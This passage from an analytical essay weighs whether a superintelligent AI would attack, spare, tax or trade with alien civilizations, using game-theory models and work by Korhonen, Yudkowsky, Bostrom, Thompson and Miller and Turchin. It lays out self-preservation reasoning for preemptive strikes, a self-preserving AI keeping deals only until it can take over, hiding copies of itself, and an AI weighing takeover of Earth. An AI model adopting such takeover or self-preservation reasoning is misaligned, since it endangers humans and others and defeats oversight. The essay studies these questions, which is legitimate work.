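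In that time, a weak neighbour could become a strong one. Any fast spacecraft is a weapon if it doesn't slow down. By Korhonen's figures, one tonne moving at half the speed of light carries as much energy as 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, about half the energy of all the nuclear weapons on Earth. Each of the 35-tonne probes that Armstrong and Sandberg designed for that speed would carry about 18 times the energy of that arsenal. A civilization that saw one coming could not tell whether it was meant to settle or to attack until it began to brake.

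Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis worry that these conditions lead to a Hobbesian trap, in which each side attacks because it fears that the other will attack first. Suppose two civilizations each get 100 if both hold back. If only one strikes, it gets 90 and its victim gets 0. If both strike, each gets 30. Peace is the best result for both. But if one side thinks there is a chance *q* that the other will strike, holding back is worth 100(1 − *q*) on average, and striking is worth 90(1 − *q*) + 30*q*. Striking is better once *q* exceeds 25 per cent. Each side knows that the other is making the same calculation, so each may raise its estimate of *q* past 25 per cent because it thinks the other is afraid, even if neither wishes the other harm.

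Game theorists call striking the *risk-dominant* choice in this example because it does better against an opponent who is equally likely to strike or hold back. But if a successful surprise attack were worth only 50, *q* would have to exceed 62.5 per cent for striking to be the better choice. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis took their own game from the Cold War, and *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) quotes their warning that it "might be premature" to conclude that humanity ought to strike first.

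### The dark forest

The best-known version of the argument comes from Liu Cixin's 2008 novel *The Dark Forest*, which compares the universe to a forest full of hidden hunters who shoot anyone they find. Chao Yu developed it into a scholarly argument in 2015, and Naudé applies it to alien AI. The argument has two premises. The *suspicion chain* is that no civilization can be certain of another's intentions. The *technology explosion* is that a less advanced civilization may suddenly overtake a more advanced one. Naudé concludes that a civilization has an interest in hiding and in destroying any other it discovers.

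He supports this with two small games. In one, an alien civilization picks up a signal from Earth and can strike, reply or stay silent. Striking has a positive value because it removes a possible future enemy, and the other choices are worth 0. The civilization therefore strikes, but only because Naudé gives striking no downside. He mentions that an attack might reveal the attacker's position but leaves this out of the payoffs. Yu starts from the same premises but, in passages that Dam quotes, warns that more advanced civilizations might notice an attack and advises a civilization that discovers another to reduce contact instead of eliminating it.

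Naudé also cites Gale and colleagues, who suggest that AIs may not see each other as threats because evolution did not shape them as it shaped us. But like Omohundro's chess robot, an AI could have a reason to attack without feeling fear or hatred.

Naudé also argues that humanity should develop AI faster, because we may need it to defend ourselves against an alien one. This would achieve little if others are as far ahead as he supposes. If an alien AI had a head start of a million years, building ours 50 years sooner would close 1/20,000 of the gap.

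### A simple model

The costs that Naudé omits are easy to add. Suppose an AI cares only about surviving. If it waits, there is a chance *p* that the rival eventually destroys it. If it strikes, there is a chance *f* that the strike fails and brings fatal retaliation, and an independent chance *t* that third parties destroy it for attacking. It survives with probability 1 − *p* if it waits and (1 − *f*)(1 − *t*) if it strikes, so striking is better if

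*p* > *f* + *t* − *ft*

When the chances are small, *ft* is negligible, and a strike pays only if *p* exceeds *f* + *t*.

If *p* is 5 per cent and *t* is 2 per cent, striking improves the AI's chance of survival when *f* is 1 per cent, because the total risk of striking is about 3 per cent. When *f* is 5 per cent, the total risk rises to about 7 per cent, and the AI is safer not striking. The two options are equally risky when *f* is about 3.1 per cent. The decision can therefore depend on whether the AI is 99 or 95 per cent sure of avoiding fatal retaliation, and it may have to judge this without having fought such a war before. Korhonen doubts that any civilization would survive enough of these wars to become good at predicting them.

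### The danger of waiting

The argument for a high *p* is that small risks add up. A rival with a one in a million chance of attacking in any year would have a 63 per cent chance of doing so within a million years. American advocates of preventive war reasoned similarly early in the Cold War. Korhonen recounts that in 1954 a study group of the Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed starting a war with the Soviet Union before the Soviets had enough thermonuclear weapons to be a serious menace. The two countries never fought that war, but a single case is weak evidence about the odds.

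Risks add up to near certainty over time only if they don't shrink fast enough. If the yearly risk began at 1 in 10,000 and halved every century, the total would never exceed about 2 per cent. A successful strike would also remove only one rival, so an AI with 100 equally dangerous neighbours would still have 99, and each further attack would carry its own risks.

Because civilizations probably differ in age by millions of years, most rivals would be either too weak to threaten the AI soon or too strong for it to destroy, though weak ones could still grow. Dam quotes a 2024 study by Kuusela and Roy, which found that a strong civilization may attack if it expects another to surpass it and is unsure of the other's intentions. But their model assumes that attacks arrive instantly and always destroy a weaker target completely, so *f* is zero against any rival that is still behind. Korhonen assumes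 that technology eventually reaches practical limits. If so, a young civilization could catch up with a mature AI but never get far ahead of it.

An AI can also lower *p* by keeping backups around other stars, which would reduce the danger from retaliation and third parties too. If backups cut all three risks to a hundredth of their former size, striking would be safer in nearly the same cases as before, but the AI would be comparing risks of 0.05 per cent and 0.03 per cent. Self-preservation would then give it very little reason to attack or to refrain, and even a mild preference for leaving others alone could be enough to keep it from attacking.

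Backups don't protect against everything. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, JordanStone (2025) lists self-replicating machines, strange matter and vacuum decay (the collapse of empty space that Turchin discusses) as dangers that might destroy a civilization spread across a galaxy. JordanStone argues that the risk grows with time and with the number of independent actors. If 1,000 civilizations each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing such a disaster in any million years, the chance that at least one does so within 30 million years is about 95 per cent.

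An AI that believed a neighbouring civilization could accidentally destroy it would have a reason to eliminate or permanently supervise its neighbours, however friendly they were. Threatening to retaliate would not help, because threats don't prevent accidents. The risk of an accident is a better argument for attacking than fear of a deliberate attack, but it needs evidence that a civilization could cause a disaster large enough to destroy the AI. Nobody knows, for example, whether any technology could trigger vacuum decay.

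### Survivors and retaliation

According to Korhonen, an attacker escapes punishment only if it identifies every target that matters, hits them all hard enough, permanently destroys the victim's ability to retaliate, and faces no third party able and willing to attack it. If the attacker is 95 per cent sure of each of these four conditions, its chance of being punished is 18.5 per cent. At 90 per cent each, the chance is 34 per cent.

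If the attacker is 95 per cent sure of each condition, the first three give an *f* of about 14 per cent and the last gives a *t* of 5 per cent. To bring the total below a *p* of 5 per cent, the attacker would have to be about 98.7 per cent sure of each of the four. But Korhonen assumes that every failed strike is punished. A crippled victim might be unable to hit back, or might prefer to hide. If only a third of failed strikes brought fatal retaliation, *f* would fall to about 5 per cent.

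Even a few survivors could be dangerous later. If 5,000 people survived and their population grew by 1 per cent a year, it would reach seven billion after about 1,400 years. (Korhonen gives about 700 years, which would need growth of 2 per cent.) An attacker that wanted safety for millions of years would have gained very little. It could leave machines behind to hunt for survivors, but that would take considerably more resources.

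The victim may have backups too. If a strike has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each site, it has about a 90 per cent chance of destroying all of ten sites, but only about a 37 per cent chance of destroying all of 100. A civilization is therefore easiest to destroy while it is on one planet. Korhonen thinks humanity could establish a permanent foothold in space within 100 to 200 years, which is shorter than the 400-year delay he calculates for an attacker 200 light years away.

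An AI could avoid this delay by sending armed probes in advance. *Hunters in the dark* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2013) applied game theory to this "deadly probes" scenario. It resembles the Berserker hypothesis, in which a civilization sends out probes that systematically neutralize others before they become dangerous. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) describes this hypothesis as a possible reason we have found no signs of other civilizations. A probe already in orbit could detect a planet's first radio signals within seconds and attack before anyone had left, so *f* might be tiny.

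Korhonen replies that a hostile civilization a billion years old would have had time to place sentinels around most stars, and would be foolish to wait until its victims had developed technology before attacking. Our survival is therefore some evidence that there is no sentinel here, though we could not have observed our survival if one had already attacked.

A probe near the rival civilization would also weaken the case for attacking. It could watch the inhabitants, learn their language by interacting with them, and discover their plans without centuries of delay. This would remove much of the uncertainty behind the Hobbesian trap. An AI able to destroy the civilization at any moment could safely wait, or it could prevent the inhabitants from launching spacecraft, which would protect the AI nearly as well as killing them.

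### Attack and defence over long distances

*In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz, 2025) argues that military conflict in space favours whoever attacks first, which could increase the incentive to attack. The paper is about states on Earth, whose satellites are close together by astronomical standards. The advantage of attacking first may be very different between stars or galaxies.

*Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (Millidge, 2025) argues that in a war between two galaxies of roughly equal strength, the defender would have the advantage, partly because it could spread out over billions of moving habitats. An attacker in Andromeda would have to aim at the Milky Way using information 2.5 million years old, and its weapons would take at least as long to arrive. Over those five million years, changing speed by only one metre a second would put a habitat more than 1,000 times the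 distance from Earth to the sun away from its predicted position.

In a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), Millidge adds that invasion ships, like probes sent to settle a galaxy, would have to carry fuel to brake. A projectile doesn't need to stop, but it can only destroy a target, not occupy it.

Lasers are less promising than Millidge suggests. An anonymous online critique, *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*, objects that diffraction would spread the beam, and this seems correct. A one-micrometre infrared beam from a mirror one kilometre across would be almost 400 times as wide as the distance from Earth to the sun when it reached Andromeda. Combining many mirrors over an enormous area could narrow it. But diffraction hurts the attacker more, because the defender can fire at much closer targets. At one light day, the same beam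 would be only about 60 kilometres wide.

Very fast projectiles are the main difficulty for the defender. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* considers a vessel travelling so close to the speed of light that, after a year's flight, its signals would arrive only 0.15 seconds before it did. A defender could not see it in time to react, and would have to predict its path. But the vessel could hardly steer. If it could accelerate only about as fast as a falling object on Earth, it could shift sideways by less than 50,000 kilometres in that year. It could hit a planet, whose orbit is easy to predict, but would probably miss a habitat that kept changing course.

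*We can guess what intergalactic war would look like*, a video essay by Robert Wiblin based on Millidge's analysis, similarly distinguishes mature civilizations, which would probably keep whatever galaxies they settled first, from present-day humanity, which is unusually vulnerable because it lives in a few predictable places. If this is right, *p* is low and *f* is high between two mature civilizations, so neither has much reason to strike. A young civilization is easy to destroy but not yet dangerous, so an AI worried about what its neighbours might become would have the most reason to attack while they were still on their home planets.

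It could also protect itself by settling empty territory before its rivals did. Naudé quotes an argument by Miller and Felton that even a peaceful civilization might prudently colonize its neighbourhood in self-defence.

### Neighbours that nobody has seen

Other civilizations might see an unprovoked attack and decide that the attacker is too dangerous to leave alone. The target might even be a decoy. Korhonen suggests that an advanced civilization could build one that looked primitive, wait to see who attacked it, and then destroy the attacker.

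Witnesses might not act, though, because punishing an attacker is dangerous and each would prefer that somebody else did it. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma, and Dam describes how Navarro and Pereau apply it to attacks on a newly discovered planet. The same mathematics applies to punishment. Suppose the harm each witness expects from acting is half as large as the benefit it gets from seeing the attacker punished. In the equilibrium where all witnesses are equally likely to act, the chance that at least one does is 75 per cent with two witnesses, but falls towards 50 per cent as their number grows. A crowded galaxy might therefore deter an attacker less than the number of witnesses would suggest.

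In *Saved by the Dark Forest*, Jebari and Asker (2024) argue that finding one civilization nearby would suggest that there are many others we have not observed, and that something may be preventing them from attacking. If two civilizations each assume that the other is unlikely to strike, they avoid the Hobbesian trap. This gives an AI a reason to lower its estimate of *p*. The effect on *t* depends on what prevents the attacks, which the paper leaves open. If civilizations hold back because they fear punishment, *t* is high, but if they hold back because their targets have strong defences, an attack might go unpunished.

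Dam examines how much an AI could conclude without knowing who else is there. In his main example, the AI knows that a rival will attack in every period after the first, with a 99 per cent chance of destroying the AI each time. The AI's strikes work 90 per cent of the time, and other dangers give it a 10 per cent chance of dying in any period. Over three periods, it can expect to be alive at the start of 2.63 of them if it keeps striking and 1.91 if it does nothing. Dam proves that striking is sure to remain the better choice, whatever else the AI believes, only if the AI puts the chance of an unseen agent acting at 44.5 per cent or less. If the AI looks 200 periods beyond the first, that limit falls to 3.9 per cent.

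This is a worst-case result. Above the limit, doing nothing is better under some possible belief, but striking may still be better under the belief the AI actually holds, so Dam recommends neither.

He also gives an example where a strike protects the AI from third parties. The strike reveals the AI to a weak attacker, which attacks at once. That attack makes the AI slightly less likely to still be there, so a strong attacker uses its only weapon elsewhere. On average, the AI is alive at the start of 4.87 of the seven periods if it strikes and 1.97 if it does nothing. The example is contrived, but it exposes a flaw in the simple model. The decision depends on how much a strike changes the danger from third parties, and a strike could reduce that danger.

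### When the attacker is an AI

An AI that plans for billions of years has to consider dangers that a human government would ignore, which raises *p*. It can also spend centuries gathering information before it decides. Waiting is less useful if rivals develop quickly by the AI's own clock. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, about seven weeks pass on board a probe for every year in the galaxy. In the more extreme case that *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* considers, less than an hour passes. Dangerous rivals could then seem to appear suddenly, which would give the travellers a strong motive to hide or attack first.

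An AI that copies itself is harder to destroy, but any of its copies could start a war. Suppose it has 1,000 copies, too far apart to consult each other, and each has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to attack another civilization. The chance that at least one will do so is about 99 per cent. Korhonen warns that retaliation would probably not be very selective, so the other copies might also be harmed.

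An AI might be better than a government at making credible threats. Leaders who had already lost a nuclear war might see no point in revenge, but an AI could give itself a final goal of retaliating, as in Shulman's idea about deterring attackers. Convincing a rival light years away would be difficult, because even if the AI sent its code, the rival could not check that the AI was running it.

Two AIs might also combine their goals. Suppose they dispute 100 galaxies, the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and the war would make 30 of the galaxies useless. By fighting, the first AI would gain an average of 42 usable galaxies and the second 28. If they instead built a joint successor that used 60 galaxies for the first AI's goal and 40 for the second's, both would do better. An AI that valued survival only as a means to its goal could accept this and shut itself down.

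A treaty with the same division would be less secure. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that a self-preserving AI would keep a deal only until it could take over. Knowing this, the other side might attack while it still had the advantage. In the example, suppose the first AI's chance of winning a war will soon fall from 60 to 40 per cent, and it expects the second AI to then demand 60 galaxies and leave it 40. The first AI does better to fight now, for an average of 42 galaxies. If its chance of winning will fall only to 50 per cent, it does better to keep the peace and accept 50 galaxies.

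Powell and Krainin, whose work Dam summarizes, studied such wars between states. They argue that a declining state attacks a rising one if power is shifting too fast for the benefits of peace to compensate.

A merger would avoid this problem because neither AI would remain to break the agreement. But each would have to be sure that the other had not hidden a copy of itself, and software is easy to hide. A treaty might work without that assurance if defence is as strong as Millidge thinks, because an AI waiting for a chance to take over may never get one.

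## Reasons to spare a civilization that poses no threat

A civilization that has never left its planet can't endanger an AI that controls a galaxy. The AI has no reason to attack it in self-defense, but may still have a use for its star. The inhabitants' survival then depends on whether the AI has a reason to leave the star alone.

### What sparing a civilization would cost

In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, an AI that left one system alone would give up one star in 100 billion. If it held a million such galaxies, it would give up one in 10¹⁷.

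An AI could spare a civilization without giving up the whole star. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky considers an AI that surrounds the sun with solar collectors but leaves a gap that lets light reach Earth. The AI would forgo about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the sun's output. Keeping people alive would take much less. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so all of humanity needs about 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

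The AI would give up much more if it spared more than existing civilizations on their home planets. Leaving a civilization 1,000 neighbouring stars to grow into would mean giving up one part in 100 million of the galaxy. If one star in ten had a planet with microbes, and the AI left them all alone in case civilizations arose there, it would give up a tenth of the galaxy, ten billion times as much as it would by sparing one inhabited system. An AI might therefore kill no one but still confine existing civilizations or prevent new ones from arising.

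The AI's makers are in a worse position than civilizations it meets later. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years of Earth. A new AI that left the sun alone would give up nearly all the mass within its reach, at least until its probes arrived at other stars.

### An AI that cares slightly

Suppose an AI would give up as many as 100 stars, only a billionth of its galaxy, to keep a civilization alive. Sparing the civilization requires giving up one star, so the AI would do it. An AI that didn't care about the civilization at all would take that star, no matter how many others it had.

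Yudkowsky compares asking for the gap in the collectors to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he would have to want to pay. If he gave $77 each to randomly chosen projects, his money would run out after about 2.2 billion of them, and there are far more possible projects than that.

Whether slight concern for aliens protects them also depends on what exactly the AI values. Suppose it values a star in alien hands a thousandth as much as a star it uses for puppet shows. Every star is then worth more to it as puppet shows, so it takes them all. A large galaxy helps the aliens only if the AI values their survival itself, and values it more than one additional star. *But why would the AI kill us?* makes a similar point about horses. People no longer need horses' labour, but horses are still around because some people like having them around.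 An AI would likewise have to like having humans around more than it liked whatever it could build from their bodies.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that most possible minds don't value minds unlike themselves. Thorstad's objection to counting relabelled goals applies here too, since trained minds may not resemble a random sample of possible minds. Human writing is full of concern for others, and many people expect an AI trained on it to pick up at least some of that concern. In the discussion of *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, one commenter accepted Yudkowsky's claim about superintelligences that don't care, which leaves open whether superintelligences would care.

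Tests of current models give this hope limited support. GPT-4o raised moral objections in Thorstad's tumour example, and one agent refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, though hundreds of others joined. But those agents believed that restraint would lower their chances of passing. An AI would give up almost nothing by sparing one star, so it might spare an inhabited planet even if its concern were too weak to have stopped those agents.

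In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs adopt preferences just because the concepts appear in their training data. They suspect that adopting preferences this way is a human quirk connected with peer pressure and our tribal ancestry. Even if an AI came to want "free people getting what they want", they expect its other preferences to distort that one. People who love nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might similarly want to edit them. It might also grant every wish, including someone's wish to destroy humanity, hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or count nematodes as people.

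These objections apply somewhat differently to aliens. An AI could leave a distant planet alone without interpreting its inhabitants' wishes, so this aim is simpler than giving them what they want and may be easier to do well. But an AI may be less likely to want to spare aliens, because a concern learned from human writing might never extend to creatures that don't resemble humans.

Yudkowsky and Soares also mostly expect such a preference to disappear once the AI reflects on its values and rewrites itself. This partly conflicts with the argument that agents tend to preserve their goals. The AI might drop its slight concern for others while resolving conflicts among its preferences, but it would have some reason to keep that concern.

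### Trade with a much stronger agent

People sometimes argue that a superintelligence would gain more by trading with us than by destroying us. They appeal to the law of comparative advantage, under which two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Trade reduces the work this takes from 26 hours to 25 for the more productive country, and from 50 hours to 45 for the other.

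But the law compares trading with not trading, not with seizing the other country's land. Yudkowsky points out that horses could still be sent to glue factories after cars arrived, because their work wasn't always worth the hay they ate. An alien civilization could likewise make useful things with its sunlight and still lose that sunlight to an AI that could make more with it.

Thompson's *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) makes a more careful case for exchange. His AI wants zinc that humans own and doesn't value their welfare. He concludes that it will take everything only if humans can neither punish it nor move to a rival AI's territory, and it is too impatient to wait for future zinc. A civilization on one planet probably couldn't punish or escape an AI from another star, so its safety would depend on the AI's patience.

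In this case, Thompson expects a patient AI to tax people, taking only as much as leaves them willing to go on producing. Let T be what it collects each year in tax. If it instead takes everything, it gets S in the first year and only s in each later year. It does at least as well by taxing if

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

where δ is its discount factor, the weight it gives next year's zinc compared with this year's. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the AI taxes as long as δ is at least about 0.67. Thompson expects a digital AI to be patient enough, since it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan.

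The result depends on his assumption that s is less than T, which means the AI is worse off in later years without a productive population. This is reasonable for zinc that people have yet to produce, but not for a star. If the AI could replace the inhabitants with machines that brought in 60 a year, the threshold would be 60/40, or 1.5, which is higher than any discount factor can be. A more patient AI would then have even more reason to seize the star.

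Thompson suggests that an AI might leave mundane production to humans because it has better uses for its computing power, such as interstellar engineering. That makes sense while machines are scarce. But an AI that could take Mercury apart in 31 years could soon build all the machines it needed, and those machines would compete with the inhabitants for sunlight.

Thompson also considers an AI that has only one opportunity to take from people. They could produce just enough to live on until it paid them in advance, because it can't steal what doesn't exist yet. A civilization could withhold next year's zinc in this way, but not its star, which already exists. If the AI needs nothing that people produce, Thompson suggests they might pay it not to harm them. He adds that greater harm gives them more incentive to find a way to pay, but the incentive doesn't give them more to pay with.

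A civilization that survived by being useful might have little freedom. Thompson describes the AI as a rational autocrat or slave-owner that would keep its subjects healthy only as far as this increased their output. He also warns that designing AIs to care only about the near future could backfire, because an impatient AI has more reason to plunder. This danger applies mostly to the AI's makers, since it would have little reason to send probes to another galaxy.

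### What an AI could learn

A weak civilization could most plausibly offer knowledge, because the AI might not be able to get it from lifeless matter. *Message to Any Future AI* argues that humans may be worth more to an AI than their atoms, for example as workers or in simulations of the past that help it solve the Fermi paradox.

An AI worried about rivals could learn from a second example of life. If that life had originated independently, the AI would have reason to expect more neighbours. It might also learn what kinds of AI to expect elsewhere by watching the civilization develop its own.

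However, the AI would learn about the independent origin soon after arriving, and wouldn't need the inhabitants to survive for that. It could learn the rest by studying a detailed scan of the planet. It could even run the scan forward many times under different conditions, which it couldn't do with the planet itself. But the scan would leave out anything the AI hadn't known to record, and small errors would grow until the simulated history no longer matched what would have happened on the planet. The planet itself would therefore keep some scientific value, though perhaps less each year as the AI learned from it.

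Curiosity could easily justify watching a civilization for a million years before building collectors around its star. A star like the sun shines for about 10 billion years, so the AI would lose only about a ten-thousandth of the star's light by waiting. But curiosity would protect the inhabitants only until the AI had more to gain from their star than from watching them, and a curious AI might also experiment on them.

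*Epistle to the Successor* (Chakrabarti, 2025) is a letter asking future AIs to be nice to life on Earth. It is meant to start a discussion about which arguments for niceness would make sense to an AI with radically different concepts and values. Such an argument could appeal to an AI's curiosity, since an AI can want information without sharing anyone's values, or to its fear of being watched.

### Restraint under unknown observers

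Even if a civilization can't retaliate, a stronger power might punish an AI for destroying it. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) uses "cosmic host" to mean any entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. They might be galaxy-spanning civilizations, superintelligences, gods, or the operators of a computer simulation we live in. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite and so contain infinitely many advanced civilizations.

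Members of the host might follow shared norms, either because their values had converged or because they had found ways to cooperate. A newcomer would have a self-interested reason to respect those norms if the host's treatment of it depended on its behaviour. Bostrom thinks the host could influence even regions it can't reach, by predicting how an AI there would behave and using that prediction to decide what to do with things the AI cares about elsewhere.

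Suppose an AI owns one galaxy, and an observer might take it all away as punishment for destroying a civilization. Sparing the civilization means giving up one part in 100 billion of the galaxy, so the AI should spare it if doing so lowers its risk of losing everything by more than 1 in 100 billion. Any mind would struggle to be that sure that nobody was watching.

Unknown observers might want the opposite, though. If the AI sees a one in a million chance of punishment for taking the star and the same chance for leaving it, the two risks cancel out. Bostrom describes several hosts that might not protect the weak. Their norms could give more influence to civilizations that are powerful or control more energy. If misaligned AIs nearly all had the same goal and made up most of the host, they might welcome another AI with that goal, even if it sought a lot of resources. If misaligned AIs instead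 tended to have competing goals, the host might prefer humans to build an aligned AI, because human values seem easier to satisfy with limited resources.

The possibility that the AI is in a simulation raises a similar problem. The operators might be testing whether it treats weaker beings well, or they might be studying how an unrestrained AI expands and have no use for one that holds back.

There is some reason to think that an AI is more likely to be punished for destroying a civilization than for sparing one. A power that was once weak, or that fears meeting someone stronger, could benefit from a norm that protects the weak, and few powers would gain much from punishing an AI for leaving one star alone. But the AI would be guessing about minds it had never met. If it acted on chances as small as 1 in 100 billion, it would also have to take seriously the chance that a harmless neighbour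 might one day accidentally cause a galactic disaster, which is a reason to destroy that neighbour. An AI that ignored such small chances might ignore both the risk of punishment and the risk of an accident.

*What can we say about the cosmic host* asks whether Bostrom's idea is mostly unfalsifiable. It concludes that the idea needs better support for its assumptions about what AIs and aliens would want and how similarly they would think. *Modeling distant superintelligences*, an entry in Arbital's online reference on AI alignment, gives engineers a reason to keep an AI from considering these questions. An AI that models alien minds in enough detail might create beings that can suffer, or come under the influence of a dangerous mind it is imagining. But preventing an AI from ever thinking about aliens would also leave it with no reason to fear their judgement.

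Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, takes nearly the opposite approach and suggests deliberately making an AI care about what distant AIs do. Engineers would give it a second goal that other AIs could satisfy using almost no resources, for example by each producing a particular one-megabyte file. Without ever communicating, each AI would act on its prediction of what the other would do in return, an arrangement called acausal trade. A distant AI that cared about young civilizations could produce the file in exchange for better treatment of the people near our AI.

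Leaving out a very small term, the AI's total value would be

U = U₁(1 + γU₂)

where U₁ is the value it gets from its main goal (assumed to be positive), U₂ is the share of distant AIs that produce the file, and γ is the weight on the second goal. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants paperclips and has 100 billion galaxies, with γ set at 0.1. He writes that it would give up a billion galaxies to persuade 1 per cent of the other AIs to produce the file. His formula actually gives about 100 million, because U₂ would rise by 0.01 and U by only one part in 1,000.

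Even if the distant AIs captured only 1 per cent of that benefit, only 1 per cent of them had any human-friendly values, and those values carried only 1 per cent of the weight in their decisions, humanity would still get about 100 galaxies by the corrected figure, or 1,000 by Bostrom's. If each galaxy had a few inhabited systems, those in the AI's territory would add up to only a few galaxies' worth of stars, so either amount would be more than enough to spare every existing civilization there.

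Bostrom accepts that an ordinary paperclip maximizer might never make such a trade, for instance if it valued only paperclips it had made itself. Engineers would have to add the second goal, which is meant to protect the weak but could create a new danger. The goal depends on the share of AIs that produce the file, and the AI could raise that share by preventing the appearance of AIs that wouldn't. This could give it a reason to stop new civilizations from arising. To prevent this, Bostrom suggests excluding from the count any AI that ours could have affected.

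### The proposal to warn aliens

*Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*, which James Miller and Turchin posted in November 2025, proposes using existing radio transmitters to warn other civilizations before a superintelligence takes control of the transmitters. The message would tell aliens not to run any code or build any machine described in a signal from Earth until they had verified that no malicious AI controlled the planet. This would counter the self-copying messages that Turchin fears.

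Miller and Turchin also hope to influence the AI on Earth. If aliens ignored its messages, it would have to rely on slower probes, so it would gain less from a takeover and might be less willing to risk one. Suppose a takeover has a 90 per cent chance of success and a prize worth 100, giving it an expected value of 90, while cooperating with people is worth 80. If the AI's probes could travel at 99 per cent of the speed of light, having to rely on them would reduce the volume it could cover in a given time by at most about 3 per cent. That would lower the expected value only to about 87, so the AI would still attempt the takeover. If its probes travelled at half the speed of light, the prize could fall by as much as seven-eighths, which would make cooperation the better choice.

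The message would also ask aliens to treat an AI better if it had treated its creators well, and promise that humanity would do the same for AIs that aliens created. The AI would have to consider that aliens might have received the request. If the message went to Andromeda, a reply would take about five million years to arrive, and the AI couldn't treat silence as evidence that nobody had received it until then. Miller and Turchin add that the text would enter the AI's training data, which might lead the AI to give more weight to the possibility that aliens exist.

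Several commenters on *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* doubted that a warning would benefit anyone. One argued that it could help only civilizations at about our stage, a stage that lasts perhaps a couple of centuries. Another asked what use it would be to a more advanced civilization, which would presumably already have an aligned AI or be an AI itself. Someone replied that an advanced civilization could help us. The two objections suggest a problem with the promise of reciprocity, because the civilizations that most need the warning are too weak to reward or punish the AI, and those strong enough have little need of it.

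However, a weak civilization could become strong before the probes arrived. A defender of the proposal pointed out that even if the probes travelled at 90 per cent of the speed of light, a civilization in Andromeda would have about 280,000 years after the signal arrived to build defences, and might then avenge humanity. It would know from the signal what was coming, whereas a civilization without one would have to notice a distant star growing dim. One sceptic thought the signal might just make the AI hurry.

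Commenters also asked whether anyone could receive such a message. One wanted to know how much it would cost to reach even a civilization with our technology at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the sun. Supporters answered that distant civilizations might have enormous receivers, but nobody gave a detailed calculation. Andromeda is almost 600,000 times as far away as Proxima. If a dish 100 metres across could pick up the signal at Proxima, a receiver in Andromeda would have to be about 59,000 kilometres across, more than four times as wide as Earth. The recipients would also have to understand the message. A commenter suggested first testing whether physicists without a guide could decipher CosmicOS, the artificial language that Miller and Turchin mention.

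Others feared that the message would invite an attack, or give aliens the idea of building an AI of their own. Miller and Turchin reply that any civilization able to harm us probably knows about life on Earth already, since our atmosphere has shown signs of it for hundreds of millions of years. But the warning, unlike those signs, would reveal that Earth may soon produce a dangerous AI. A civilization that attacks future threats while they are still weak might treat that as a reason to strike.

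Miller and Turchin also acknowledge that the warning would do harm if humanity succeeded in building an aligned AI. When that AI tried to contact its neighbours, they might refuse to trust anything it sent, because its makers had told them not to.

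## Whether other expanding civilizations would do the same harm

Other civilizations might be right to distrust an aligned AI from Earth, because an AI can serve its makers faithfully and still take its neighbours' stars. Human settlers could also take those stars without an AI in charge.

*Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) distinguishes selfish from universalist ethics. A selfish civilization values life, happiness or other goods only when they are its own, while a universalist one values them equally wherever they occur. Human ethics is often selfish in this sense because it counts only human interests, even when it asks people to be generous to each other.

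Baum and colleagues point out that even universalists might destroy us if they could produce more of what they value without us. The AI in Soares's parable would count as a universalist if it valued a puppet show staged by aliens as much as one of its own. The inhabitants' safety therefore depends on what an expander values, as well as on whether it favours its own kind.

### Three expanders at the same star

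Suppose an expanding civilization reaches a star with one inhabited planet, whose people have never left it. A misaligned AI would spare them only if it happened to value their survival more than what it could make with the sunlight they need.

An AI that serves human wishes would spare inhabited planets if enough people wanted it to, but how many is enough depends on how it settles disagreements. If it followed the majority, an inhabited planet could be destroyed because most people didn't care about it. Suppose it instead divided a galaxy of 100 billion stars equally among eight billion people, giving them about 12 stars each, and let them trade. If one person in 1,000 gave up a star to protect an inhabited one, they could save eight million inhabited systems.

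Human settlers might want the planet itself because they need somewhere to live, whereas an AI could use almost any star. Settlers could also do harm unintentionally. Baum and colleagues list diseases and invasive species among the dangers of contact, though they note that life from different planets may be too dissimilar to interact. They add that a civilization may contain factions with different aims, so an encounter can change course when power shifts. Settlers would leave the planet alone only if they valued its people enough to stay away and could stop any group among them that didn't.

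Concern for all life might not be enough to protect inhabited planets either. By Yudkowsky's figures, the sunlight falling on a planet like Earth could in principle support about 200,000 times its present population. A civilization that wanted only to maximize the number of lives would have reason to take over the planet and fill it with beings that use energy more efficiently. To spare the inhabitants, it would also have to value the people who already exist, or their right to their own world.

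Baum and colleagues describe a more troubling case, in which universalists value civilizations themselves. If they expected humanity to spread and destroy other civilizations, they might attack us early to protect the rest. An AI from Earth with the same values might attack a young civilization that resembled ours.

Competition doesn't have to force an expander to be ruthless. *Spreading happiness to stars seems* (2012) considers two civilizations that start 10 light years apart, one of them slower by one part in a trillion. After 10 billion light years, the slower one would have lost only about a hundredth of a light year. Variations in the distances between stars would matter far more. The difference in speed would become decisive only over distances much greater than anyone could cross in an expanding universe. An expander could therefore go around a few inhabited systems without falling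 far behind.

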